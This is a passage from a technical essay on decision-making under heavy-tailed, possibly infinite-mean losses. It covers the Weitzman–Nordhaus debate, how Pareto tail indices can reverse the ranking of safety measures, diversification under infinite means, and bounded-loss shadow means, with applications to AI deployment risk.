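A deeper criticism comes from Nordhaus, who points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. It describes how bad the future might be, but an agency needs to know how much a policy would improve it. That improvement can be finite even when the expected loss is infinite.

In his example, the expected harm from asteroid impacts is infinite because of the very worst ones, which no policy can prevent. Those impacts do the same damage under every policy, so they do not affect which policy is best. The same holds whenever a policy adds a benefit that does not depend on the uncertain quantity, because the uncertain part cancels when policies are compared. The measure that removes the first 10 units of each loss has this structure. It leaves the expected loss infinite, but its expected saving is finite, at 3.9 units.

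But the argument applies only when policies don't change the extreme tail. A and B both reduce losses of every size, and they differ most over the largest ones, so no losses cancel when the two are compared. For such pairs, Nordhaus has shown that a comparison can be possible even when expected loss is infinite, but not that it always is.

A second asteroid, which society can deflect for $10 trillion, illustrates the opposite case. If an impact would reduce consumption to zero and η is above 1, society should pay to deflect it however small the probability of impact, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus regards this as absurd and attributes it to the utility function. As with the cap that is worth buying at any price, the conclusion depends on an infinity, but here the infinity comes from how the loss is valued instead of from its size.

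Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, reply to the dismal theorem within its own framework. They show that where the stochastic discount factor applies, the best amount to spend on protection against climate change is finite, because an infinite price for the first tiny unit of future consumption does not make a larger amount infinitely valuable. Similarly, the square root of x has an infinite slope at x = 0 but reaches only 1 at x = 1.

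Karp's *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy* (2009) gives an example in which consumption a century from now equals today's with probability 95% and is zero with probability 5%. The first unit set aside for the future is infinitely valuable, because someone with nothing might receive it. After that, everyone has something, and each further unit is worth less. With η = 2, society should set aside 13% of current consumption if it discounts future welfare at 1% a year, and 21% if it discounts at 0.1%. Karp points out that even without discounting, society would never set aside more than half. The infinite value of the first unit therefore implies that society should transfer something, but gives very little guidance on how much.

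This reply assumes that what society transfers to the future will survive any catastrophe. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, proves that a finite optimum exists quite generally under that assumption, but rejects the assumption as unrealistic. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. Horowitz and Lange also recognise this limit, and say that in general the analyst must consider jointly how valuable extra consumption would be in each possible future and how much the investment would yield there.

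Millner replaces the guaranteed transfer with spending that changes the probabilities of different temperature rises. Let the probability density of a rise T fall as T^(−g), where more spending may increase g, and let consumption fall as T^(−γ). The effect of spending on expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

If expected utility is finite at every level of spending, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If it is finite only above some level, society should spend at least that much. If it is finite at no level, every policy leaves expected utility infinitely low. Millner then caps temperatures at a finite limit and raises the limit. If this process yields a best policy at all, that policy is to spend everything.

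Which case applies depends on numbers that researchers have not settled. Millner takes g = 2 from a simple physical model of climate feedbacks and γ = 2 from DICE, Nordhaus's widely used economic model of climate change. The condition then requires η below 1.5. With a steeper damage function, for which γ is about 6.7, it requires η below 1.15. Since a common choice for η is 2, the infinity can remain after policies are introduced, without any unusual assumption.

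A and B resemble the case where no amount of spending helps, because neither changes the tail index. Horowitz and Lange's reply would help an agency decide how large a food reserve to build, provided the reserve would survive. It doesn't help decide whether to make harmful events rarer or smaller when the mean is infinite either way.

### Removing the infinity

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, concedes that society would not pay 100% of its output. He treats the infinity as a formal way of saying that uncertainty about the tail can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Analysts can remove it by truncating the distribution or changing the utility function, and he thinks some such correction must be right. But the recommended spending then depends on the details of the correction.

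Weitzman also responds to Nordhaus's objection that constant relative risk aversion produces extreme results. Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his own climate models, and Weitzman argues that if replacing it changes their results, those results were never as robust as they appeared. This is a fair point against the precision of existing estimates, but it doesn't show that the infinite estimate is nearer the truth.

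According to Millner, objections that the theorem has no bearing on policy, or that the tail might be thin, are formally valid but apply only to the original model, and the problem returns under modest extensions. Objections to the utility function, however, succeed. If utility is bounded, so that even the worst outcome is only finitely bad, expected utility always exists. Millner adds that the choice between two policies is then insensitive to events of sufficiently small probability, however low the bound.

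Which probabilities are "sufficiently" small to ignore safely depends on the two policies and on how bad the worst outcome is. The floor under consumption in the original paper already makes utility bounded, but a 0.5% chance of catastrophe was still enough to justify paying 83% of consumption. Millner's own calculations support this. With one family of bounded functions, the price of future consumption changes by a factor of about 10^8 as a single parameter moves from 0.001 to 1. Above 1 the price hardly changes, so the problem goes away for anyone with a good reason to choose a value above 1.

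What counts as a good reason is partly an ethical question, because the parameter represents how bad a society considers its own ruin. Asking individuals may not settle it. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded but the total is not, because a vanishingly small fraction of people are extremely averse to risk. The construction needs some people with unlimited risk aversion, which is no more realistic than unlimited losses, but it shows that a small sample of the public could miss the people whose preferences most affect the total.

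Nordhaus and Weitzman end up disagreeing less about method than about the burden of proof. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) finds no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman still wants economists to carry out such analyses, try many assumptions about the extremes, and respect any conclusion that holds under all of them. But he expects analysts who leave out the tail to justify doing so, while Nordhaus thinks the theorem's assumptions are too strong to justify placing that burden on anyone. Weitzman may well respect a ranking of B over A, because B leaves the smaller expected loss under any cut-off applied to both, and the choice of cut-off changes only the size of B's lead.

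## The view that infinite means reverse some rankings

Suppose measure A prevents 40% of harmful events and measure B halves the loss from every event. B leaves the smaller expected loss whenever the mean is finite. But if the loss has a tail index of 0.5, its mean is infinite and B is more likely than A to leave a loss above any given threshold, so an agency that kept its finite-mean ranking would choose the riskier measure. The effect of diversification can also reverse, because for many infinite-mean losses, spreading a fixed exposure over several independent risks raises the chance of exceeding every threshold.

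For diversification, the ranking reverses at a tail index of 1, where the mean becomes infinite, but for A and B it reverses at about 0.74. B therefore still does better against the largest losses when the index is between about 0.74 and 1, even though the mean is infinite.

### Fewer events or smaller events

Suppose the loss from one event, X, follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 unit. Under A, the residual loss exceeds a threshold x only if A misses the event and X is above x. Under B, it exceeds x only if X is above 2x. For thresholds of 1 unit or more, the probabilities are

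0.6 × x^(−α) under A, and (2x)^(−α) = 0.5^α × x^(−α) under B.

With no measure, the probability that the loss exceeds x is x^(−α). A reduces this probability to 60% of its original value for any tail index α, while B reduces it to 0.5^α of that value.

The share of dangerous events that B brings below the threshold depends on how much rarer an event of twice the size is. When α is 2, an event above 2x is a quarter as likely as one above x, so halving every loss brings 75% of dangerous events below the threshold. When α is 0.5, an event above 2x is 71% as likely as one above x, so halving every loss brings only 29% of them below it, fewer than the 40% that A prevents.

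At this tail index, A also does better than B at thresholds below 1 unit. A leaves some loss in 60% of cases, while B leaves a loss above any such threshold in more than 70%. A is therefore better by first-order stochastic dominance. Adding independent losses preserves this dominance, so the year's total loss is also less likely to exceed any given threshold under A, regardless of the number of events.

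Comparing quantiles gives the same result in units of loss. With α = 0.5 and no measure, one event in a hundred causes a loss of more than 10,000 units. That figure falls to 3,600 under A and 5,000 under B. In general, A multiplies the large quantiles by 0.6^(1/α), and B multiplies them by 0.5 whatever the value of α.

| Tail index | Chance of exceeding a large threshold, A | Same, B | Large quantiles, A | Same, B |
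|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 64% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 77% | 50% |

(All figures are percentages of the value with no measure.)

The two measures are level when 0.5^α = 0.6, which gives

α = ln 0.6 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.74.

An infinite mean is not enough to reverse the ranking. Between 0.74 and 1, the mean is infinite, but B still protects better against large losses. At 0.8, for example, B is less likely than A to leave a loss above any threshold higher than 0.95 units. A does better only at lower thresholds, because it leaves no loss in 40% of cases.

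The ranking also doesn't change at the boundary. When α is exactly 1, A leaves 60% of the chance of a large loss and B leaves 50%. They leave the same proportions of any finite expected loss. The exceedance comparison diverges from the expected-loss comparison as α moves away from 1 in either direction.

The two criteria can therefore disagree when the mean is finite. Suppose a stronger version of A prevents 60% of events, and α is 2, so the mean loss per event is 2 units. This version of A leaves an expected loss of 0.8 units and B leaves 1 unit, so expected loss favours A. But A leaves 40% of the original chance of exceeding a large threshold, while B leaves 25%. A's advantage in expected loss comes from low thresholds, because it leaves 60% of events with no loss.

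For a measure that prevents a fraction f of events and one that shrinks every loss by a fraction s, the crossover is at

α = ln(1 − f) / ln(1 − s).

With f = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the crossover is at a tail index of about 1.32. Below it, the stronger A is better at every threshold, including for every infinite-mean Pareto loss, so the ranking by thresholds disagrees with expected loss only when the mean is finite. An agency that wants to know whether the tail changes its ranking needs the crossover for its own pair of measures, because knowing whether the tail index is above or below 1 is not enough.

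It may also need a better estimate of α than is available. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which are below the crossover at 0.74 and would put A ahead. But the difference is small: at 0.65, A leaves 60% of the chance of a large loss and B leaves 64%. An estimate near 0.74 from the 100 largest events on record has a standard error of about 0.07 even under ideal conditions, so the true value could be on either side of the crossover.

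### How A can be better when B usually wins

B still leaves the smaller loss in 60% of single events, even at tail indices where A is better at every threshold. With α = 0.5, B leaves the smaller total loss in about 63% of very long series of events.

These facts are compatible because A can beat B by a much larger factor than B can beat A. B always leaves half of the original total, so A can never leave more than twice as much as B. But when A stops the largest events, it can leave a tiny fraction of what B leaves. An agency that wants to avoid regretting its choice might still prefer B, since B would more often prove to have been the right one. If the agency cares only about how much the country loses, it should compare the two distributions, and at α = 0.5 that comparison favours A.

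B beats A when a common cut-off applies to the original losses, but it can lose to A when the cut-off applies to the residual losses instead. With α = 0.5, counting every residual loss above a million units as a million gives an average loss of about 1,199 units under A and 1,414 under B. If the original losses cannot exceed a million units, A's average stays the same and B's falls to about 1,000, so B has the lower expected loss.

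### Spreading a fixed exposure

Diversification also makes losses more frequent but smaller. Someone who bears half of each of two independent risks, instead of all of one, suffers twice as many losses, each half as large. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) describe pooling this way in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* and ask which effect is stronger.

For large thresholds, the calculation for A and B gives the answer. Doubling the number of losses doubles the chance of exceeding the threshold, and halving their size multiplies it by 0.5^α, so together they multiply it by

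2 × 0.5^α = 2^(1−α).

Spreading exposure across two risks instead of one makes a very large loss more likely when α is below 1 and less likely when α is above 1. The switch happens exactly where the mean becomes infinite, because doubling the number of risks and halving the size of each cancel out in the expected loss. With α = 1.5, spreading makes a very large loss 29% less likely. With α = 0.5, it makes one 41% more likely, and spreading across ten risks makes one about 3.2 times as likely as with a single risk.

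The theorem that Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved is stronger, because it covers every threshold and not only large ones. Let X_1 to X_n be independent losses from the same Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, and let w_1 to w_n be positive shares that add up to 1. Then, for two or more losses,

P(w_1X_1 + … + w_nX_n > x) > P(X_1 > x)

for every x above the minimum loss. Whoever holds the spread exposure has a higher chance of exceeding any threshold than someone who holds the same total exposure to a single risk.

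For two losses with α = 0.5 and equal shares, the probability on the left is √(2x − 1)/x, compared with 1/√x for a single loss. Chen, Embrechts and Wang trace a formula for this case to a 2002 paper by Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann.

| Threshold | All of one risk | Half of each of two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 86.6% | 1.22 |
| 10 | 31.6% | 43.6% | 1.38 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 1.41 |
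| 10,000 | 1.00% | 1.41% | 1.41 |

The proof is short when α is 1 and the shares are equal. If either loss is above 2x − 1, the average of the two is above x, because the other loss is at least 1. Each loss has a probability of 1/(2x − 1) of being that large, so the chance that at least one of them is comes to

1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

For every x above 1, this probability is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single loss exceeds x. One very large loss is enough to make the average large, and with two risks there are two chances of such a loss. For α below 1, raising each loss to the power 1/α turns it into a Pareto loss with tail index α. This makes spreading exposure across two risks look even worse, because the average of the transformed losses is at least as large as the original average raised to the same power.

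Such a result cannot hold for independent losses that vary and have a finite mean. A single loss and a weighted average of several have the same mean, so the areas under their exceedance curves are equal, and neither curve can be above the other at every threshold. Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that, with a finite mean, the relation can hold only if all the losses are always equal, in which case spreading across them has no effect.

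### Who has to accept the result

Anyone who prefers smaller losses and judges a choice only by the probabilities of its outcomes should prefer the single risk. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* points out that this includes a bank that measures its risk by a quantile of its losses, and a firm with limited liability, for which all losses beyond bankruptcy are equally bad.

It does not straightforwardly include the textbook risk-averse person, who has a concave utility function. For that person, both choices have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility cannot rank them. Stochastic dominance can still guide the choice, but only as a principle separate from expected utility.

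The usual formal defence of diversification fails for a similar reason. It ranks losses by variability using convex order, which compares the averages of all convex functions of the loss. Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, show that this ordering loses its ordinary meaning when the mean does not exist. For example, it treats a Cauchy variable and twice that variable as equally variable, though the second is twice as spread out. Exceedance probabilities can still be compared meaningfully when the mean does not exist.

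### From Pareto losses to wider families

An infinite mean alone does not guarantee the diversification result either. The St. Petersburg lottery pays 2^k with probability 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and has an infinite mean. If the payments are losses, a single one has a 25% chance of being 8 or more. The average of three independent ones has a 23.8% chance, so spreading over three risks is better at that threshold. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and also proves that moving from one such risk to two, or from two to four, does not lower the chance of reaching any threshold.

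For Pareto losses, the theorem extends from a comparison with a single risk to a comparison between any two degrees of spreading, so ten equal shares are worse than nine, and nine are worse than eight. If losses follow a Pareto distribution only above some level c, the comparison still holds at every threshold above c, whatever the smaller losses look like. This is useful because few real losses follow a power law over their whole range.

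Catastrophes are usually rare, and the theorem covers rare losses too. Each loss can be zero unless a triggering event occurs, and the triggers can be separate or shared. Chen, Embrechts and Wang require only that the single risk's chance of being triggered equal the average chance across the spread risks, weighted by their shares. Spreading therefore remains worse even if each hazard occurs only once in a thousand years.

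Work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the class of losses. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) credits Müller, Arab and colleagues, and Chen and Shneer with proofs for further families, including one based on the Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many heavy-tailed losses. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) applies such families to losses triggered by a rare event. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes how Chen and Shneer relaxed the independence requirement to allow some kinds of negative dependence, where one large loss makes another less likely.

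Positive dependence matters more for AI, because a shared flaw can harm many users at once. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, study losses of the form

X_i = R × Y_i,

where R is a shock common to everyone and Y_i is specific to each party. R might measure the severity of a flaw in a widely used AI model, and Y_i how heavily firm i relies on it. They identify the exact condition on the tail of R under which spreading can never help, however the individual factors Y_i depend on one another. In the comparison they use, the quantile of the combined loss is never below the sum of the separate quantiles. The condition implies that R has an infinite mean.

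In this model, common shocks reduce the harm from spreading but don't make spreading beneficial. Miao and colleagues simulated 100 Pareto losses with α = 0.8 and compared an equal split with a portfolio that had 95% of its exposure in one loss. The equal split had the higher loss at every quantile, both when the losses were independent and when they shared a shock. But the quantiles of both portfolios were lower with the shared shock. This is the opposite of the usual worry about correlation, but it makes sense in the extreme case where all the losses are always equal, because a spread portfolio is then the same as a concentrated one and spreading does no harm.

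The result can fail under other forms of positive dependence. Miao and colleagues construct two losses that always fall together either in the lowest 80% of their range or in the highest 20%, and are otherwise unrelated. Within the lower range the losses are bounded, so spreading helps at some thresholds there and hurts at others. Deciding the question therefore requires knowing how AI losses occur together, not only that they tend to.

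### Sharing losses between parties

AI developers might agree to share their losses. Under linear sharing, each member takes fixed fractions of the others' losses and gives up an equal amount of its own. Under conditional-mean sharing, the group adds up its losses, and each member pays what its own loss would be on average, given that total. The second rule is common in proposals for peer-to-peer insurance, and for finite-mean losses it makes every member's payment less variable. Miao and colleagues show that under the same condition on the common shock, plus a technical one on the individual factors, each member is more likely to pay more than any given amount than if it had stayed out of the group.

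Members who understood this would not join. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* describes a market in which each firm starts with one such loss. Firms may swap whole losses, but in equilibrium none of them holds a mixture. They can all still gain by passing losses to outsiders who have none of their own and can bear risk more easily. For AI, that might be a reason to prefer a government backstop to a mutual fund.

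Society's total loss is the same under any sharing rule, but the rule affects who bears the loss and how often each party faces ruin. An agency that ranks safety measures by this total should therefore consider the theorem only when a decision changes the exposure itself, such as how many hospitals depend on one AI system.

### Losses and gains

For gains, the same inequality means that spreading a fixed investment over independent projects with infinite-mean Pareto payoffs makes the total payoff more likely to exceed any given threshold. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that every investor who prefers more money to less does best with equal shares in these projects, even risk-seeking investors, who would rather put everything on one project if the means were finite.

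Chen and Wang cite a 2007 study by Silverberg and Verspagen that estimated tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite mean, for the financial returns from some technological innovations. AI safety research could have similar payoffs if most projects achieve little and a few prevent enormous losses.

Suppose ten independent projects each have a 1-in-20 chance of success, and the payoff from a fully funded success follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and a minimum of 1 unit. Funding one project alone gives a 0.5% chance of a payoff above 100 units. Splitting the same money equally among all ten raises that chance to about 1.6%, and raises the chance of at least one success from 5% to 40%. Splitting the money would still make a payoff above 100 units more likely if the successes were not independent, as long as each project were equally likely to succeed and the sizes of the payoffs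 were independent.

The theorem assumes that a project with a tenth of the money delivers a tenth of the payoff. Research often needs a minimum amount of funding to be useful, and a laboratory with a tenth of the money an experiment requires may learn nothing. Where funding below some level is wasted, the argument supports spreading the budget only over as many projects as the budget can fund at least to that level.

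An infinite mean can be a reason to avoid adding new sources of catastrophic loss and to back many research projects, but it gives no general reason to concentrate a safety budget.

### How far AI deployments meet the conditions

A country's hospitals might all use one AI system or split equally between two. The usual advice is to avoid depending on a single system. But if losses from a failure have a tail index of 1 or less, the theorem appears to imply that one system is better, because two systems create two chances of disaster. This conclusion depends on conditions that AI deployments may only partly meet.

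The theorem compares similar risks, but real systems may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If α is 0.5 and one system's losses are ten times as large as the other's, dividing the hospitals between them makes a very large loss about 7% less likely than using the more dangerous system everywhere. Using the safer one everywhere would be better, but that requires knowing which it is. The tail indices may also differ. When Chen, Hu and colleagues simulated losses with tail indices of 0.15 and 0.75, a more even split did not appear to be worse at every threshold.

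Independence is also doubtful. Two systems trained on similar data may share a flaw, and one attacker may target both. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* shows that the penalty for spreading remains if there is a fixed chance that both systems fail to exactly the same extent and they are otherwise independent. But the construction by Miao and colleagues shows that the penalty may disappear under other kinds of shared failure, and knowing that two systems have similar training isn't enough to tell which kind applies.

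The argument also assumes that halving the exposure halves the loss and leaves the chance of failure unchanged. This assumption is easy to miss because it is usually true in finance. If hospitals on the same system spread a failure to one another, halving the number of users might cut the loss to a quarter. Dividing them between two systems would then multiply the chance of a very large loss by 2 × 0.25^α, which is exactly 1 when α is 0.5 and less than 1 for any lighter tail. If instead a single misuse of either system could start a pandemic, the loss would not depend on how many hospitals use it. Adding a second system with the same chance of misuse would then double the risk for any tail index, even with a finite mean.

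Finally, the losses must have no ceiling near the thresholds that matter. Suppose α is 0.5 and the largest possible loss is 10,000 units from a failure in every hospital, or 5,000 from a failure in half of them. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* proves that spreading remains worse at thresholds up to the smallest share of the ceiling held by any one system, here 5,000. The chance of a loss above 5,000 is 1.4% with one system and 2.0% with two. The chance of a loss above 6,000 is 1.3% with one system and about 0.04% with two, because both would have to fail, at least one of them severely.

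A government that most fears the collapse of its whole hospital network should therefore still want more than one system, even if records of smaller failures follow a power law with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang describe work by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden on insurers with bounded heavy-tailed losses, who can be harmed by a little diversification but helped by a lot. If the same holds here, comparing one system with two would be a poor guide to whether the country should have twenty.

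## The view that losses are bounded and the ranking survives

A loss cannot be larger than what exists to lose. No cyberattack can destroy more wealth than the world has, and no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. Because losses have an upper limit, their mean is finite, however slowly the probability of large losses falls below that limit. On this view, infinite means come from extending a fitted curve to losses that cannot happen.

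This reply is strong when comparing measure A, which prevents 40% of events, with measure B, which halves every loss. As long as B halves the loss that actually occurs, it again leaves the smaller expected loss for any tail index and any ceiling, so an agency can rank the two without knowing the ceiling. The law of large numbers also applies again, so B will almost certainly leave the smaller total loss over enough events. With a heavy tail and a high ceiling, however, that may take far more events than anyone will ever see.

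*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) lists ceilings for many kinds of loss. A firm can lose no more than its capitalisation, and the energy of an earthquake limits the harm it can do. Some ceilings are weaker than they look. For example, reinsurance contracts almost always cap the claim, but a reinsurer with many contracts on the same source of risk can lose many times the cap on a single contract.

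For other pairs of measures, the ranking can depend on the size of the finite mean, and therefore on the ceiling. The agency then has to find the ceiling or show that the ranking is the same for any ceiling.

### Bounds from ice cores and economic history

Nordhaus looked for a ceiling on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Uncertainty about this number leads to the dismal theorem's result, that the amount society would pay for protection grows without limit. Weitzman had assumed a 5% chance that the warming, including slow feedbacks, would exceed 10°C, and a 1% chance it would exceed 20°C.

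Nordhaus derives his upper bound on climate sensitivity from the Vostok ice core, an Antarctic record of temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together because carbon dioxide warms the planet and warming releases more carbon dioxide. A regression of temperature on carbon dioxide attributes all of the shared movement to the first effect, so its coefficient should be larger than the true sensitivity. The coefficient is about 13°C, or 10.8°C after adjusting for the stronger warming at high latitudes. Nordhaus concludes that analysts should probably cut off the distribution at around 12°C. The average sensitivity across 18 climate models is 3.2°C.

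The reasoning about the direction of the error is sound, but it relies on evidence from past climates. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before industrialisation, and had passed 390 by the time he wrote. A feedback that starts only at higher temperatures, such as a large release of methane from the seabed, might not appear in the ice core record.

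Warming could still be catastrophic if it were capped at 12°C. Weitzman cites an estimate that at 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would be fatal after about six hours of exposure.

Nordhaus's other evidence is the record of economic disasters. Two further samples gave exponents of 3.87 for the 50 largest disasters in a group of 24 relatively developed countries and 2.31 for the 30 largest declines over periods of 5 to 25 years, similar to those from his main sample. Disasters were common in the main sample, where output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods. But if the exponents are tail indices, even the lowest is well above 1, so the mean would be finite without any ceiling on losses.

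Nordhaus fits these exponents to the ratio of output before a disaster to output after it. A country that loses 90% of its output has a ratio of 10, and one that loses 99% has a ratio of 100. The share of output lost cannot exceed 100%, but the ratio has no upper limit. Whether a loss has an upper limit can therefore depend on how the analyst measures it, which matters for extinction.

The tail can matter even when the mean is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail. Nordhaus separates cases like this, where rare events matter but the best policy settles as the analyst includes rarer ones, from cases where it never settles. For example, if planners are deciding how far from an earthquake fault to build, and the safe distance keeps growing from 100 metres to 200, 400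 and 1,000 as they consider ever rarer earthquakes, no distance is best. Analysts can test a ranking of safety measures in the same way, by raising the ceiling on losses and checking whether the order changes.

### A finite mean from an apparently infinite one

Some losses have a well-known upper limit. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 armed conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, scaling the deaths in each to the world population of 2015. The largest conflicts follow a power law with a tail index of about 0.63, which would imply an infinite mean if deaths had no limit. But no scaled death toll can exceed the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, and Cirillo and Taleb use that limit to compute a finite mean.

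1. They replace each loss Y with a transformed loss, where L is the smallest loss in the analysis and H is the ceiling:

   φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Ordinary losses hardly change. For example, 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. But the transformed value grows without limit as losses approach the ceiling. The death of half the population, 3.6 billion people, becomes 5 billion, and the death of 99% becomes 33 billion.

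2. They fit a power law to the transformed losses above a high threshold. These losses have no ceiling, so the fit does not contradict anything known about them.

3. They reverse the transformation and calculate the mean. With tail index α and a scale parameter σ, it is

   L + (H − L) × e^(ασ/H) × (ασ/H)^α × Γ(1 − α, ασ/H),

   where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral.

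The resulting distribution follows the power law over the range of recorded losses and then falls below it, reaching zero probability at the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb call its mean the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after scaling, the sample average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, capping deaths at 7.7 billion. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report a sample average of 13.9 million deaths and a shadow mean of 20.1 million.

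Neither shadow mean matches the parameters published with it, which give about 30.5 million for wars and 57 million for epidemics. The figure of 20.1 million seems to come from using a scale parameter for the whole record where the formula needs the one for losses above the threshold. The corrected figures would still be well above the sample averages, which supports the main point that a record without the largest possible events will usually make the mean look too small.

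The method's estimates depend on the ceiling, though not very strongly. Raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for wars from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. When the tail index α is below 1 and the ceiling H is very high, the mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α), so at α = 0.63 a tenfold higher ceiling would multiply the mean by about 2.4. Cirillo and Taleb accept that their conclusions hold only if the ceiling's order of magnitude is right.

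Analysts cannot estimate the ceiling from the data, because no conflict in the record killed more than 19% of the people then alive, and curves with and without a ceiling are almost identical up to that point. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a statistical test for a ceiling but warns that analysts often cannot tell whether their data have one. The test assumes that there is no ceiling and looks for evidence against that assumption, so a failure to find such evidence does not show that losses are unlimited.

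Cirillo, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), describes the averages for war deaths as "necessarily finite, even if difficult to estimate". We know the most people a war could kill to within a few per cent, but the upper limit on monetary losses is harder to determine.

### How high the ceiling has to be

The next two calculations are original illustrations, not published results. The first compares two measures that cost the same, when losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 0.8:

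- Measure C removes half of the part of each loss below $1 billion. It might speed up routine repairs.
- Measure D removes a tenth of the part above $1 billion. It might slow the spread of a failure from one country to another.

Only about one event in 250 causes a loss above $1 billion, so D usually saves nothing. The part of a loss below $1 billion averages $15.9 million, so C saves about $8 million per event wherever the ceiling is, provided it is above $1 billion. If the ceiling is H million dollars, and any larger loss counts as H, D saves an average of

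0.5 × (H^0.2 − 1,000^0.2) million dollars.

D's saving grows without limit as the ceiling H rises, and D replaces C at the top of the ranking once H exceeds about $3.1 trillion.

World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, and the world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion. It is unclear which of these is the ceiling on losses, because a catastrophe could destroy existing wealth and also reduce output for years. But the choice does not affect the order here. D ranks first with either ceiling, saving $17.9 million per event at $100 trillion and $25.5 million at $500 trillion.

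A company might reach the opposite conclusion because it can lose no more than it is worth, and very few companies are worth $3.1 trillion. Most companies would rank C first if they considered only their own losses, while a government that counts everyone's losses would rank D first. They would disagree even if they accepted the same model of how often large losses occur.

The tail index matters more than the choice between output and wealth:

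| Tail index | Ceiling above which D ranks first |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $300 billion |
| 0.8 | $3.1 trillion |
| 0.9 | $540 trillion |
| 1 | about $10^26 |
| 1.5 | none: C always ranks first |

At a tail index of 0.9, C and D have almost the same expected saving if the ceiling is the world's wealth. At exactly 1, the model without a ceiling has an infinite mean, so D's expected saving is infinite while C's is finite. Yet C ranks first under any ceiling that a real economy could reach, so a ranking based on the infinite mean would be wrong for all of them. This is the example's best evidence for the bounded view. At 1.5, C saves about $1.5 million per event and D saves at most about $6,000.

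The crossover also depends on how the analyst imposes the ceiling. Counting every loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling gives the $3.1 trillion crossover for a tail index of 0.8. Excluding those losses and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises it to about $9.5 trillion, because the largest losses then become rarer. Cirillo and Taleb's smooth transformation gives about $4.8 trillion.

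Weitzman's reply to the bounded view is that a finite answer depends on how the tail is cut off. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) applies this point to the value of avoiding a little more carbon, even though he calls the infinite result absurd. In the earlier article, he calls infinity "a side show" and illustrates the real difficulty with two curves for climate sensitivity. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The heavy-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance of more than 10°C, while the thin-tailed one gives less than one in a million. Evidence about the middle of the distribution cannot distinguish the two curves.

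A finite answer can be fragile, as Weitzman argues, but an agency that only needs to rank investments can sometimes tolerate a great deal of uncertainty about the mean. In the example with a tail index of 0.8, a fivefold disagreement about the ceiling on the world's losses changes D's saving by about 40% and leaves the order unchanged. That 40% would matter more to an agency deciding how much to spend on D.

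Chen and Wang also caution that bounding an infinite-mean model, or replacing its tail with a lighter one, may "give varying or even misleading results". Most recorded losses are far below the bound, so an unbounded model can fit bounded losses well and still predict accurately in that range. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* proves that when the bound is high enough, a more evenly spread exposure can still be more likely than a less evenly spread one to exceed thresholds over a wide range, even though all the means are finite.

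This is a good argument for using an unbounded model to describe losses of the size already seen, but it does not justify using the model's mean, because the mean depends on losses far beyond the range where the model fits.

### What the ceiling limits

The second calculation shows that the order of A and B can depend on where a ceiling applies. With a tail index of 0.5 and a ceiling of a million units, B leaves an expected loss of 1,000 units if the ceiling applies before B halves the loss, and 1,414 if it applies afterwards. A leaves 1,199 in both cases.

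In the first case, B reduces the damage that an event has done. Suppose a country's hospitals have equipment worth a million units, an attack can destroy all of it, and spare equipment replaces half of what is lost. The worst attack then leaves a loss of 500,000 units. B ranks first, as it does whenever the mean loss is finite.

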